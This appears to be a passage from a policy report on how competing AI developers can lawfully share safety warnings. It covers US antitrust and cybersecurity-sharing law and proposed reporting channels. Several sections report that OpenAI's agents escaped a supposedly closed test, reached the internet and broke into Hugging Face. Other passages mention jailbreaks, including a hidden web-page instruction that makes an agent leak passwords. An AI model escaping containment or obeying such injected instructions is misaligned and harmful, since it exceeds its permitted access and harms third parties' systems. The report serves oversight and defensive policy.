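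OpenAI also let outsiders examine what had happened. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at its offices for six days in total. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. The reviewers said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

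Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July. This excluded earlier incidents during training, so they could not judge how OpenAI had handled the first signs of trouble. That earlier period matters most for whether OpenAI could have warned others sooner. Redwood Research states that the reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a similar review with METR, which would have access to all the records of Anthropic's three incidents.

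On 27 August, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published an open letter on cyber defence. They warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more common in the coming months and that there was only a "limited window" to prepare. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* reports that they called on governments to coordinate their defences, share intelligence and provide funding. They also asked frontier developers to improve their testing and to give defenders money, training and access to models, but named no sums. The article mentions no request for developers to tell each other when their own tests go wrong.

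OpenAI and Irregular came closer to that in their own statements. Irregular called for clearer ways to share information between organisations, with rules agreed in advance for sensitive evidence such as records of what a model did. It also promised a public paper on how to run such tests safely. OpenAI said on 4 August that it would set up clearer procedures for reporting incidents in outside tests, and would bring together other developers, independent testers and government institutes to improve shared practices. OpenAI didn't promise to warn a rival directly, and it set no deadline for doing so.

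## US antitrust and cybersecurity law on sharing between competitors

In August 2026, OpenAI said it would bring other developers together to improve how they test agents. Because these companies are competitors, US antitrust law limits what they may tell each other and agree on, though it doesn't forbid them from meeting.

Suppose developer A charges $10 for a given amount of model use and privately tells developer B that the price will rise to $12 next month. B had wanted to charge more but feared losing customers to A. Now B can raise its price too, and both companies' customers pay more even though nobody signed an agreement. Advance news of a release date can have a similar effect. If B learns that A's next model won't come out before June, B can delay its own and spend less on improving it.

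Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever their effects, such as those whose only purpose is to fix prices or limit output. Courts judge others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The federal antitrust agencies normally apply the rule of reason to exchanges of information.

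### The 2014 policy statement

Some companies hesitated to share information about hackers with competitors because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. To reassure them, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two agencies that enforce that law, issued the *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* on 10 April 2014. The statement concludes that properly designed sharing of this kind is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

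The agencies look at the purpose of an exchange, the kind of information in it and its likely effect on competition. When companies share cyber threat information, their purpose is almost always to protect their networks. The information is usually technical, such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious program or the internet address behind an attack, and reveals nothing about the sender's prices, output or business plans, so sharing it is unlikely to help companies raise prices or to weaken their incentive to innovate.

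The agencies had reviewed only one cybersecurity exchange before they wrote this. In October 2000, the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit serving the energy industry, that it didn't intend to challenge the institute's plan to share security practices, vulnerability information and possibly live reports of attacks. The plan prohibited discussion of prices, purchasing and future product innovation. AI developers would find the ban on discussing future products harder to follow, because a warning about what a new model can do often also reveals information about a future product.

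The institute got its answer through a business review, in which an organisation describes its plans and the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to object. AI developers could also ask for a review.

Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) pointed out that the agencies' 2014 policy statement contained no "safe harbor" or protection from lawsuits, which many companies wanted from Congress. The agencies warned that they could still act if companies used exchanges of security information as cover for fixing prices or dividing up markets.

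The 2014 statement took its general approach from guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the agencies had issued in 2000. The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described them as still working on the replacement in July. The 2014 statement still seems influential, since the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division alluded to it in September 2026 when discussing AI safety.

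### What the 2015 Act protects

In December 2015, Congress went further and passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which lets companies share a "cyber threat indicator" or a defensive measure with each other or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, even if another law would otherwise prohibit it.

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) extends the Act's term beyond addresses and domains to information needed to describe a security vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, the harm an incident caused, or most other features of a cybersecurity threat. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised attempt to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information in it. This definition excludes actions that the First Amendment protects and those that only violate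 consumer terms of service or licences.

| Protection | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Exempts the exchange of indicators, defensive measures and help with a threat | Doesn't permit boycotts or the exchange of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans |
| Liability | Requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over sharing or receiving an indicator, or over monitoring systems for threats | The company must have followed the Act's rules |
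| Disclosure | Keeps indicators sent to the government out of public records requests and preserves trade secrets and legal privilege | Doesn't stop the government from using them for listed purposes, such as prosecuting fraud |
| Regulation | Stops governments from using indicators sent to federal agencies to regulate a company's lawful activities | Indicators may inform new cybersecurity rules |

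The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* contains the antitrust exemption and several duties. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The recipient must keep the material secure and obey any lawful restrictions the sender puts on it. The duty to obey restrictions may give some legal force to a Traffic Light Protocol label, which has none by itself.

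The Act also permits a company to monitor its own systems for cybersecurity purposes. CNA notes that some of this monitoring might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules. This permission matters too because an AI developer has to find a hacker's account before it can warn anyone about it.

Sharing remains voluntary, since the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* creates no duty to share an indicator or to act on one received from someone else. A developer that ignored a rival's warning about a hacker would breach no duty under this Act, though it might have duties under other laws.

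The Act does not override contracts either. A cloud company that has promised customers not to pass their prompts to model developers is still bound by that promise. Similarly, a researcher who has signed a non-disclosure agreement with one developer can't use the Act to get around it and warn another.

These protections would probably have covered a warning from OpenAI to its rivals in June 2026, when its agents had got online from a supposedly closed test. A gap in a test's isolation fits the definition of a security vulnerability, and the Act was in force at the time. But the liability shield covers only lawsuits over the sharing and monitoring that the Act permits, so it would not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit by an organisation whose computers its agents had entered. The company's lawyers may have worried more about that kind of lawsuit.

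### Lapses and extensions

Congress passed the Act with a ten-year limit, and it expired on 30 September 2025. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a law of 12 November revived it until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days until President Trump signed another extension on 3 February, to 30 September 2026. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) reports that this extension was retroactive to the original expiry date. Companies that kept sharing during the gaps therefore appear to have regained their protection, but they couldn't have counted on that at the time.

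Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the first lapse, of about six weeks, seems to have had little effect on sharing. Companies may have expected Congress to renew the Act, or may already have had contracts and habits that didn't depend on it. A longer or permanent lapse could have a larger effect.

In September 2026 Congress extended the Act again as part of a temporary funding law, and as of mid-November it was due to expire on 11 December. A longer renewal has support from both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has held it up over free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

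The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, and on 1 November, 35 business associations urged congressional leaders to keep the extension. The Senate had not begun debating its own version, because a vote to start debate had failed in July. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) says the House bill would also add a definition of AI, but mentions no change that would make jailbreaks count as indicators under the Act.

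If the Act expires, sharing with a competitor won't become illegal, but companies would lose the statutory exemption and the protection from lawsuits. They would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law and the 2014 statement.

### Four kinds of information

Neither the 2014 statement nor the Act's definitions mention AI models, so the table applies their general wording to four things a developer might tell a rival. A court or an antitrust agency could judge the doubtful cases differently.

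| Information | 2014 statement | 2015 Act |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker's internet address | Clearly fits | Clearly fits |
| A jailbreak prompt | Probably fits | Doubtful, depending on what the jailbreak does |
| A finding that a model can help with a pathogen | Outside its subject, though similar reasoning may apply | Probably outside |
| A plan to delay a release | The kind of information it warns about | Outside the antitrust exemption |

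AI developers might share an attacker's internet address. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission gave a very similar example in 2014, explaining that knowing the source of an attack helps a company block it. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the address helps identify a cybersecurity threat if its user did something that threatened a computer system or its data. The hackers who used Claude to break into organisations in 2025 clearly met that condition. The person who used Claude to write political tweets about Kenya probably didn't, because misleading tweets may break a developer's terms but don't damage a system. OpenAI could still warn Anthropic about such a user, since the Act doesn't restrict otherwise lawful sharing, but the Act might not protect OpenAI from lawsuits.

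Even in a clear case of hacking, the Act protects the warning but not every agreement that might follow it. If A sends B an address and B decides to close the account, B has acted on its own. But if A and B agree not to serve a certain customer, they risk taking part in a boycott. This risk is greatest with model copying, because the customer they shut out may be a competing AI developer.

Under the 2014 statement's reasoning, a jailbreak prompt looks much like a software vulnerability because it is technical, the recipient needs it to protect its own model, and it contains no information about prices. It is less clear whether the Act covers jailbreaks. The Act's phrase "a method of defeating a security control" seems to describe one, but the Act defines a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. A model's training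 to refuse dangerous questions protects people outside the system, and a model that answers such a question may otherwise be working normally.

Whether the Act covers a jailbreak therefore depends largely on what the jailbreak does. The Act almost certainly covers a hidden instruction on a web page that makes an AI agent send its user's passwords to a stranger, because the attack breaches the confidentiality of information. The case for coverage is weaker for a prompt that gets a model to write code for breaking into computers, though the code may lead to an attack on somebody's system. The case is weakest for a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon, because the harm doesn't involve a computer system.

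A developer could reasonably reply that any jailbreak harms the system's integrity, because it makes the model behave in a way the developer has forbidden. But the exclusion for actions that only violate consumer terms of service may still cover an ordinary ChatGPT user who gets round a refusal. A business customer's contract may not count as a consumer agreement, so the same prompt could have a different legal status depending on who used it.

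**A finding that a model can help with a pathogen** is not cyber threat information, because the danger is to people's health. The Act mentions weapons of mass destruction only in its list of what the government may do with indicators it has already received (U.S. Code). That list doesn't make a biological finding an indicator. If the finding comes with a jailbreak, the Act may protect the jailbreak but not the rest of the message.

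The agencies say they use the 2014 statement's general method in every industry, and it would probably favour a carefully written warning. Developer A could tell developer B that models which pass a certain biology test can also help with a dangerous step in a virus experiment, and send B the test. The purpose is safety and the information is technical. The risk rises if A adds that its unreleased model passed the test last week and will go on sale in March. B doesn't need the sale date to test its own model, and knowing it helps B plan against A. The Frontier Model Forum's limits on how members use shared information reduce this risk but don't give members the Act's exemption.

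**A plan to delay a release.** The 2014 statement contrasts harmless technical information with business plans, and the Act doesn't permit exchanges about "future competitive planning". If developer A privately told rival B that it will hold back its model until June, the message would count as a business plan under the statement and as competitive planning under the Act. The exchange might still be lawful under the rule of reason, depending on its purpose and effects. An agreement that both will wait until June is much riskier, because a court could treat it as a limit on output.

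Company A can delay its own model for safety reasons without asking anyone. It can also tell Company B about the flaw that concerns it, and B may then decide to wait too. The release dates might be the same as under an agreement, but each company would have made its own decision based on a technical fact.

### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers in democratic countries go further and coordinate on safety standards and limits to development. The limits might apply to the computing power used in training or to the use of AI to build better AI. He wrote that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, and mentioned "waivers of antitrust restrictions" in a footnote.

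The scope of the waiver the companies wanted is unclear. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, some proposals were narrow, covering only specified conversations about safety. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. A waiver for exchanging test results would change current practice much less than one for agreeing when to train the next model.

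The case for a waiver resembles the earlier example of developers A and B. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each wants the others to commit before it acts. Holland & Knight thinks a safety reason is unlikely to save an agreement that a court sees as a plain limit on output, so the companies' legal worry is real. But the government could remove the disadvantage of slowing down alone by setting the same limits for everyone. Officials would then decide how fast the industry may move, so competitors would not have to agree on it among themselves.

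On 15 September, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large developers would be protecting themselves from new competitors. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he also questioned whether the companies were sincere. His concern is plausible, because a large developer can afford to comply with rules that might ruin a small one. Supporters of a waiver can answer that a bad motive wouldn't make every waiver harmful. Congress could require official supervision, admit small developers to the talks and forbid discussion of prices. That answer works for a narrow waiver but is much less convincing for a broad one.

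Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". There, a company could show officials the exact information it wants to share and the rules it would follow, which they could judge more easily than a general request for freedom to cooperate. But a meeting gives a company no legal protection. Even a favourable business review letter only states what the department intends to do, and private companies and state governments could still sue, according to Mondaq's analysis. A court might find the letter persuasive but wouldn't have to follow it.

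Two former officials also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products. But those laws may work too slowly to prevent a catastrophe that a lawsuit can't undo. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on security. His second point is strong for sharing hackers' addresses or software flaws, but it doesn't resolve Amodei's difficulty, because Amodei also wanted agreements on the pace of development.

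Much of the public argument was therefore about slowing development, and the two sides disagreed much less about sharing warnings. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by a lawyer at the firm V&E, similarly argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Companies may still hold back if they are unsure where the limits are. In April 2026, when the Act was in force, doubts about antitrust law reportedly limited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google told each other about model copying.

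Guidance with worked examples from the antitrust agencies could remove some of the doubt about what competitors may share. If the agencies said that sharing a jailbreak prompt raises no more antitrust concern than sharing an attacker's IP address, company lawyers would have a clear answer on that point. The agencies couldn't, however, extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to cover jailbreaks. They could also say which details, such as a launch date, companies should leave out when warning each other about a dangerous capability.

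Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance or quick answers to business review requests. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. Another doubted that the agencies could weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision on professional engineers. On that view, a joint slowdown that reduced competition would remain unlawful even if it made AI safer. This objection matters less for ordinary warnings, which needn't reduce competition.

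Bloomberg reported in September that the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety, according to Mondaq. The experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November, which suggests that neither agency had yet issued guidance or a business review letter on the subject.

These accounts of the dispute cite only US law and American officials, so they don't show whether the European Commission or the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has taken a position. Both enforce their own competition laws, and a US waiver wouldn't bind them. Developers that sell in Europe would also have to check a joint plan against those laws.

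## Government clearing houses and a planned industry standards body

A developer that can lawfully warn its competitors still needs a way to reach them, and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) agreement connects only six companies. Since January 2025, governments and developers have proposed or built several other channels. Most would carry information from a company to officials or the public, and few would let one developer read another's reports.

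| Channel | Who may take part | What it carries | Whether rivals see each other's reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA playbook | AI developers, suppliers and users | Voluntary reports of attacks on AI systems and flaws in them | Only if the agency or the sender passes them on | Published January 2025 |
| AI-ISAC | Undecided in February 2026 | Threats to AI security | Undecided in February 2026 | Draft memo in February 2026 |
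| Gold Eagle | Anyone can report | Software flaws found by AI | Sometimes, if they work on the same flaw | Running since July 2026 |
| Standards body | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, others undecided | Safety standards, rules for reporting incidents | Not part of the reported plan | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Paris declaration | Governments and companies that sign | Known risks, early warnings, some test results | Yes, for results in a planned public directory | Announced 9 November 2026, no timetable |

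### The CISA playbook

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps companies and public bodies defend their computer systems. In January 2025 it published a 33-page guide to sharing information about attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025) reports that about 150 AI specialists from government and industry worked on the guide, and that the preparation included two exercises in which participants practised responding to a breach.

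The guide's checklist for voluntary reports covers the incident or flaw, how the sender detected it, and which AI systems and users it affects. A company emails its report to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group with federal, international and industry partners. For example, if OpenAI discovered that someone had stolen its customers' API keys, it could report the theft, the alert that revealed it and the services involved. Anthropic would hear about the theft only if the agency or OpenAI passed the warning on.

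CISA later had fewer people to handle such reports. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that the agency was trying to fill its "depleted ranks". Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the software security firm Corridor, said in August that the government should restaff the agency and rebuild its relationships with industry.

### The AI-ISAC

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government called for an information sharing and analysis center for AI security, or AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security would create it with the Commerce Department's AI standards center and the White House cyber director's office. Other ISACs each serve one sector, such as water or finance, but this one would cover AI security in every sector. A bank that caught criminals using a chatbot to write malware could then warn the chatbot's developer as well as other banks. The FMF agreement doesn't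 allow for this because banks can't join it.

On 3 February 2026, CISA official Nick Andersen said a draft memo was still going through the government, with several options under discussion and no launch date. He wanted to balance government and industry leadership and avoid duplicating what companies already had, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He hoped a good design would spare the industry from creating "a separate, parallel group" later. The largest US developers had already created such a group ten months earlier, when the FMF's members signed their agreement.

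A private organisation called AI-ISAC launched in Florida in October 2025, but it isn't the centre in the government's plan.

### Gold Eagle and flaws found by AI

On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software flaws (White House, 2026). President Trump had ordered its creation six weeks earlier because advanced models were finding such flaws faster than programmers could fix them. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it is based in the Treasury Department, with support from CISA and other agencies. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that, at the launch, the government had not said who would run it from day to day.

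Gold Eagle's purpose covers flaws that AI finds in software, but not flaws in AI models themselves. If Claude discovers an error in the program a hospital uses to store patient records, the hospital's software needs the repair, and Gold Eagle can take the report. If someone discovers a prompt that gets Claude to explain how to make a weapon, Anthropic has to change Claude or its filters. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles Gold Eagle's reports, notified seven companies about two jailbreaks in 2025, but it did that as part of its ordinary work.

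One incident can produce both kinds of information. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found flaws in another company's software while gaining access to Hugging Face, and a report of those flaws would suit Gold Eagle. The news that the agents had escaped from a test was more useful to rival developers, but the escape is not a software flaw that Gold Eagle could help patch.

Suppose a developer's model finds a flaw in a free program that thousands of companies use to compress files.

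1. The developer submits a report through VINCE, a web platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs with the government. Anyone can use it. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) explains that senders may stay anonymous, or leave their contact details if they want to discuss the flaw with the software's makers and other researchers.
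2. Software removes duplicate reports and helps check that the flaw is real. If a rival's model has found the same flaw, nobody needs to investigate it twice.
3. Automated tools rank the report by urgency and pass it to the CERT Coordination Center.
4. The centre can contact the volunteers who maintain the program. Engineers from government and industry may help them write a fix, according to an official quoted by Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*.
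5. The volunteers release a patch, and Gold Eagle helps get the news to companies that use the program.
6. VINCE publishes the flaw and the suggested remedy. This presumably happens after the patch is ready, because earlier publication would help attackers.

Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw, and nobody has to report one. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes participation as entirely voluntary. In July, its administrators were still building a way to send details of unrepaired flaws to the affected companies without leaking them. By August, CISA was describing Gold Eagle more modestly, as a software tool that helps screen and organise reports (Jamison, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026).

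Two rival developers could join the same discussion of a flaw if both left their contact details, but the government has not announced any way for them to browse each other's reports. It has not named the participating companies, though Anthropic said it would join. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reported that developers of open-source AI models were taking part, but the White House statement mentions only "open-source software partners", who may not build AI models.

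### Doubts about Gold Eagle

Security specialists disagree about how useful Gold Eagle will be. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security told Cybersecurity Dive in August that a system for checking reports, removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected would be valuable "if it is executed well". But she thought the CERT Coordination Center had too few analysts, so reports might wait for weeks or months. Attackers can now use AI to exploit a new flaw within minutes, so even a few days' wait can be dangerous.

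Moussouris also warned that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers, who could steal from one place what they would otherwise have to gather from more than a thousand projects and companies. The FMF's collections of jailbreaks present a similar risk. She advised the Treasury to record a baseline at the start so that people could later judge whether the programme had helped. The FMF has yet to publish evidence of this kind.

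Stamos saw no need for a government clearing house because private companies were already doing the work well. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, runs a programme called Akrites with help from Anthropic, Microsoft and others. The security firm Chainguard runs another, called Athena. Both involve frontier AI companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so competitors may already be cooperating on software flaws through them. CISA says Gold Eagle will supplement such programmes (GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*).

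Gold Eagle also relies on the 2015 Act's temporary protections. A senior official said in July that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them.

Trump's June order also provided for voluntary government access to advanced models up to 30 days before their developers release them to other trusted partners. Officials could therefore learn of a dangerous capability early, but rival developers would learn of it only if the officials or the model's developer told them.

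### The planned standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-backed standards body for frontier AI. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

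The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that writes rules for US brokers and can fine or expel firms that break them. FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, while SAFA would have no government oversight. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

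The White House considered creating a regulator jointly with the industry and drafted an order, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new AI rules. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) relays this account from The Information's unnamed sources.

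SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, spell out how developers should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify independent auditors. It would also set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some in the group doubted that the government's AI standards centre had the resources for increasingly complex tests.

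The incident-reporting rules are the part of the plan closest to a channel between rivals, but the reported plan doesn't specify who would receive the reports. If they went to SAFA's staff, the staff could warn other developers without naming the sender. If the rules only standardised what each company told the public or the government, SAFA would not add a private channel. The plan as reported doesn't include exchanging jailbreaks or hackers' addresses, which the FMF agreement already covers.

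Membership was also undecided. The planners didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards might later apply to them if their models became capable enough. Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination and thought each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). But Meta belongs to the FMF, and it could miss warnings if the other three companies began to report their incidents only through SAFA.

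李 reports concern that SAFA's standards could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models. Someone who had worked with the FMF also doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and officials sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new one. This objection is reasonable, since the FMF already has a mandate to develop safety practices. SAFA could answer it by doing things the FMF doesn't do, such as certifying auditors or penalising members that conceal an incident. No launch of SAFA seems to have been reported by early December 2026.

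Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the three companies didn't need an antitrust waiver to work together on safety, but Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), the exemption would let AI companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. This would cover some warnings that the 2015 Act probably doesn't, such as a finding that a model can help with a pathogen. One unnamed source said the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, but in September no AI legislation looked likely to pass before the end of the year.

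### Promises to governments

In November 2026, US officials were still working on national standards for reporting AI incidents. Progress was more visible on a voluntary accord that six companies had signed with the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that members of the government's AI task force met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 3 December to set dates for carrying out the accord.

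Each company promised that by 31 December it would set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce how it planned to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards would follow by 31 January 2027. These controls might have caught some of the 2026 break-ins earlier, but CNA lists no commitment to share an auditor's findings with other companies.

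The Paris declaration of 9 November comes closer to a promise to share. Developers agreed to disclose known risks, plan ways to shut down their models, give early warnings and allow some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Test results that aren't sensitive would go into a public directory, where competitors could read them. The directory might show how often a model resisted misuse, but it would have to leave out the prompts that got past the model's safeguards, which rivals need to test their own models.

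BetaKit reports six signatory countries, including Canada and France, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Libnanews (2026) reports seven companies, including Microsoft. Mistral's signature is useful because the company has never belonged to the FMF. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed. The French announcement gives no timetable or penalty for breaking the promises, and the descriptions of the text don't specify whether an early warning must go to other developers or only to governments.

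### Voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting

None of these channels requires a developer to report its own failures. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that governments may require reports of serious incidents, but wants those duties kept separate from voluntary sharing. If telling Anthropic about a strange test result obliged OpenAI to file a report with a regulator, OpenAI's lawyers would probably advise it to share less.

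The FMF also sees dangers in badly written reporting rules. If the definition of an incident is vague, companies will report different things, and if it is too broad, officials may miss a serious case among hundreds of trivial ones. A tight deadline can force a company to explain an incident before it has found the cause. Officials may also lack the staff to act on what they receive, a problem Moussouris foresees at Gold Eagle even though its reports are voluntary.

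Nextgov describes the government's planned AI-ISAC as a channel for threat intelligence, software flaws and incident reports. CISA, which was helping to plan the centre, was also preparing a regulation on reporting cyber incidents. A developer might therefore fear that an informal warning to the centre would later serve as evidence that it had failed to file a compulsory report. The 2015 Act limits how regulators can use the indicators companies send them, but it doesn't clearly cover every kind of warning about AI.

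Experience with voluntary channels still gives reasons to want a duty. The 2002 survey cited by Gordon and colleagues found that many companies told no one about security incidents. In late May 2026, when the FMF agreement had been in force for more than a year, OpenAI saw models reaching the open internet from a test, and there is no record that it warned its rivals. Outsiders usually can't tell when a company has stayed silent, so the company faces no consequences.

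A reporting duty would have to apply early enough to help. If the law required a report only after an agent had entered someone else's system, the events of late May might not have counted. The FMF would leave such near misses to voluntary channels, but a precise rule could cover them, for example by requiring a report whenever an agent gets online from a test that is supposed to be closed. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report about six weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Requiring one report per faulty test, rather than one per run, would keep the number manageable.

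The deadline problem also has a fairly simple solution, which is to let the first notice state only what had happened and whether it was continuing. The company could explain the cause weeks later. Officials would then need to pass the warning to other developers, without the sender's name if possible. Otherwise a compulsory report would help the government but not the company's competitors.

The FMF cites aviation as a field with lessons for AI, and US aviation uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report accidents to the authorities, while pilots can report lesser mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA. The regulator generally doesn't use those reports to punish pilots, which gives them a reason to report errors that nobody else noticed.

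The FMF's case for keeping sharing voluntary is strongest for jailbreaks and hackers' addresses, where a frank exchange matters more than a complete record and the sender is often describing someone else's misconduct. It is weaker for companies' own failures, which they have the most reason to hide. Lawmakers could require companies to report those failures and still protect informal warnings by specifying that a message to a competitor neither triggers nor fulfils the duty to report.
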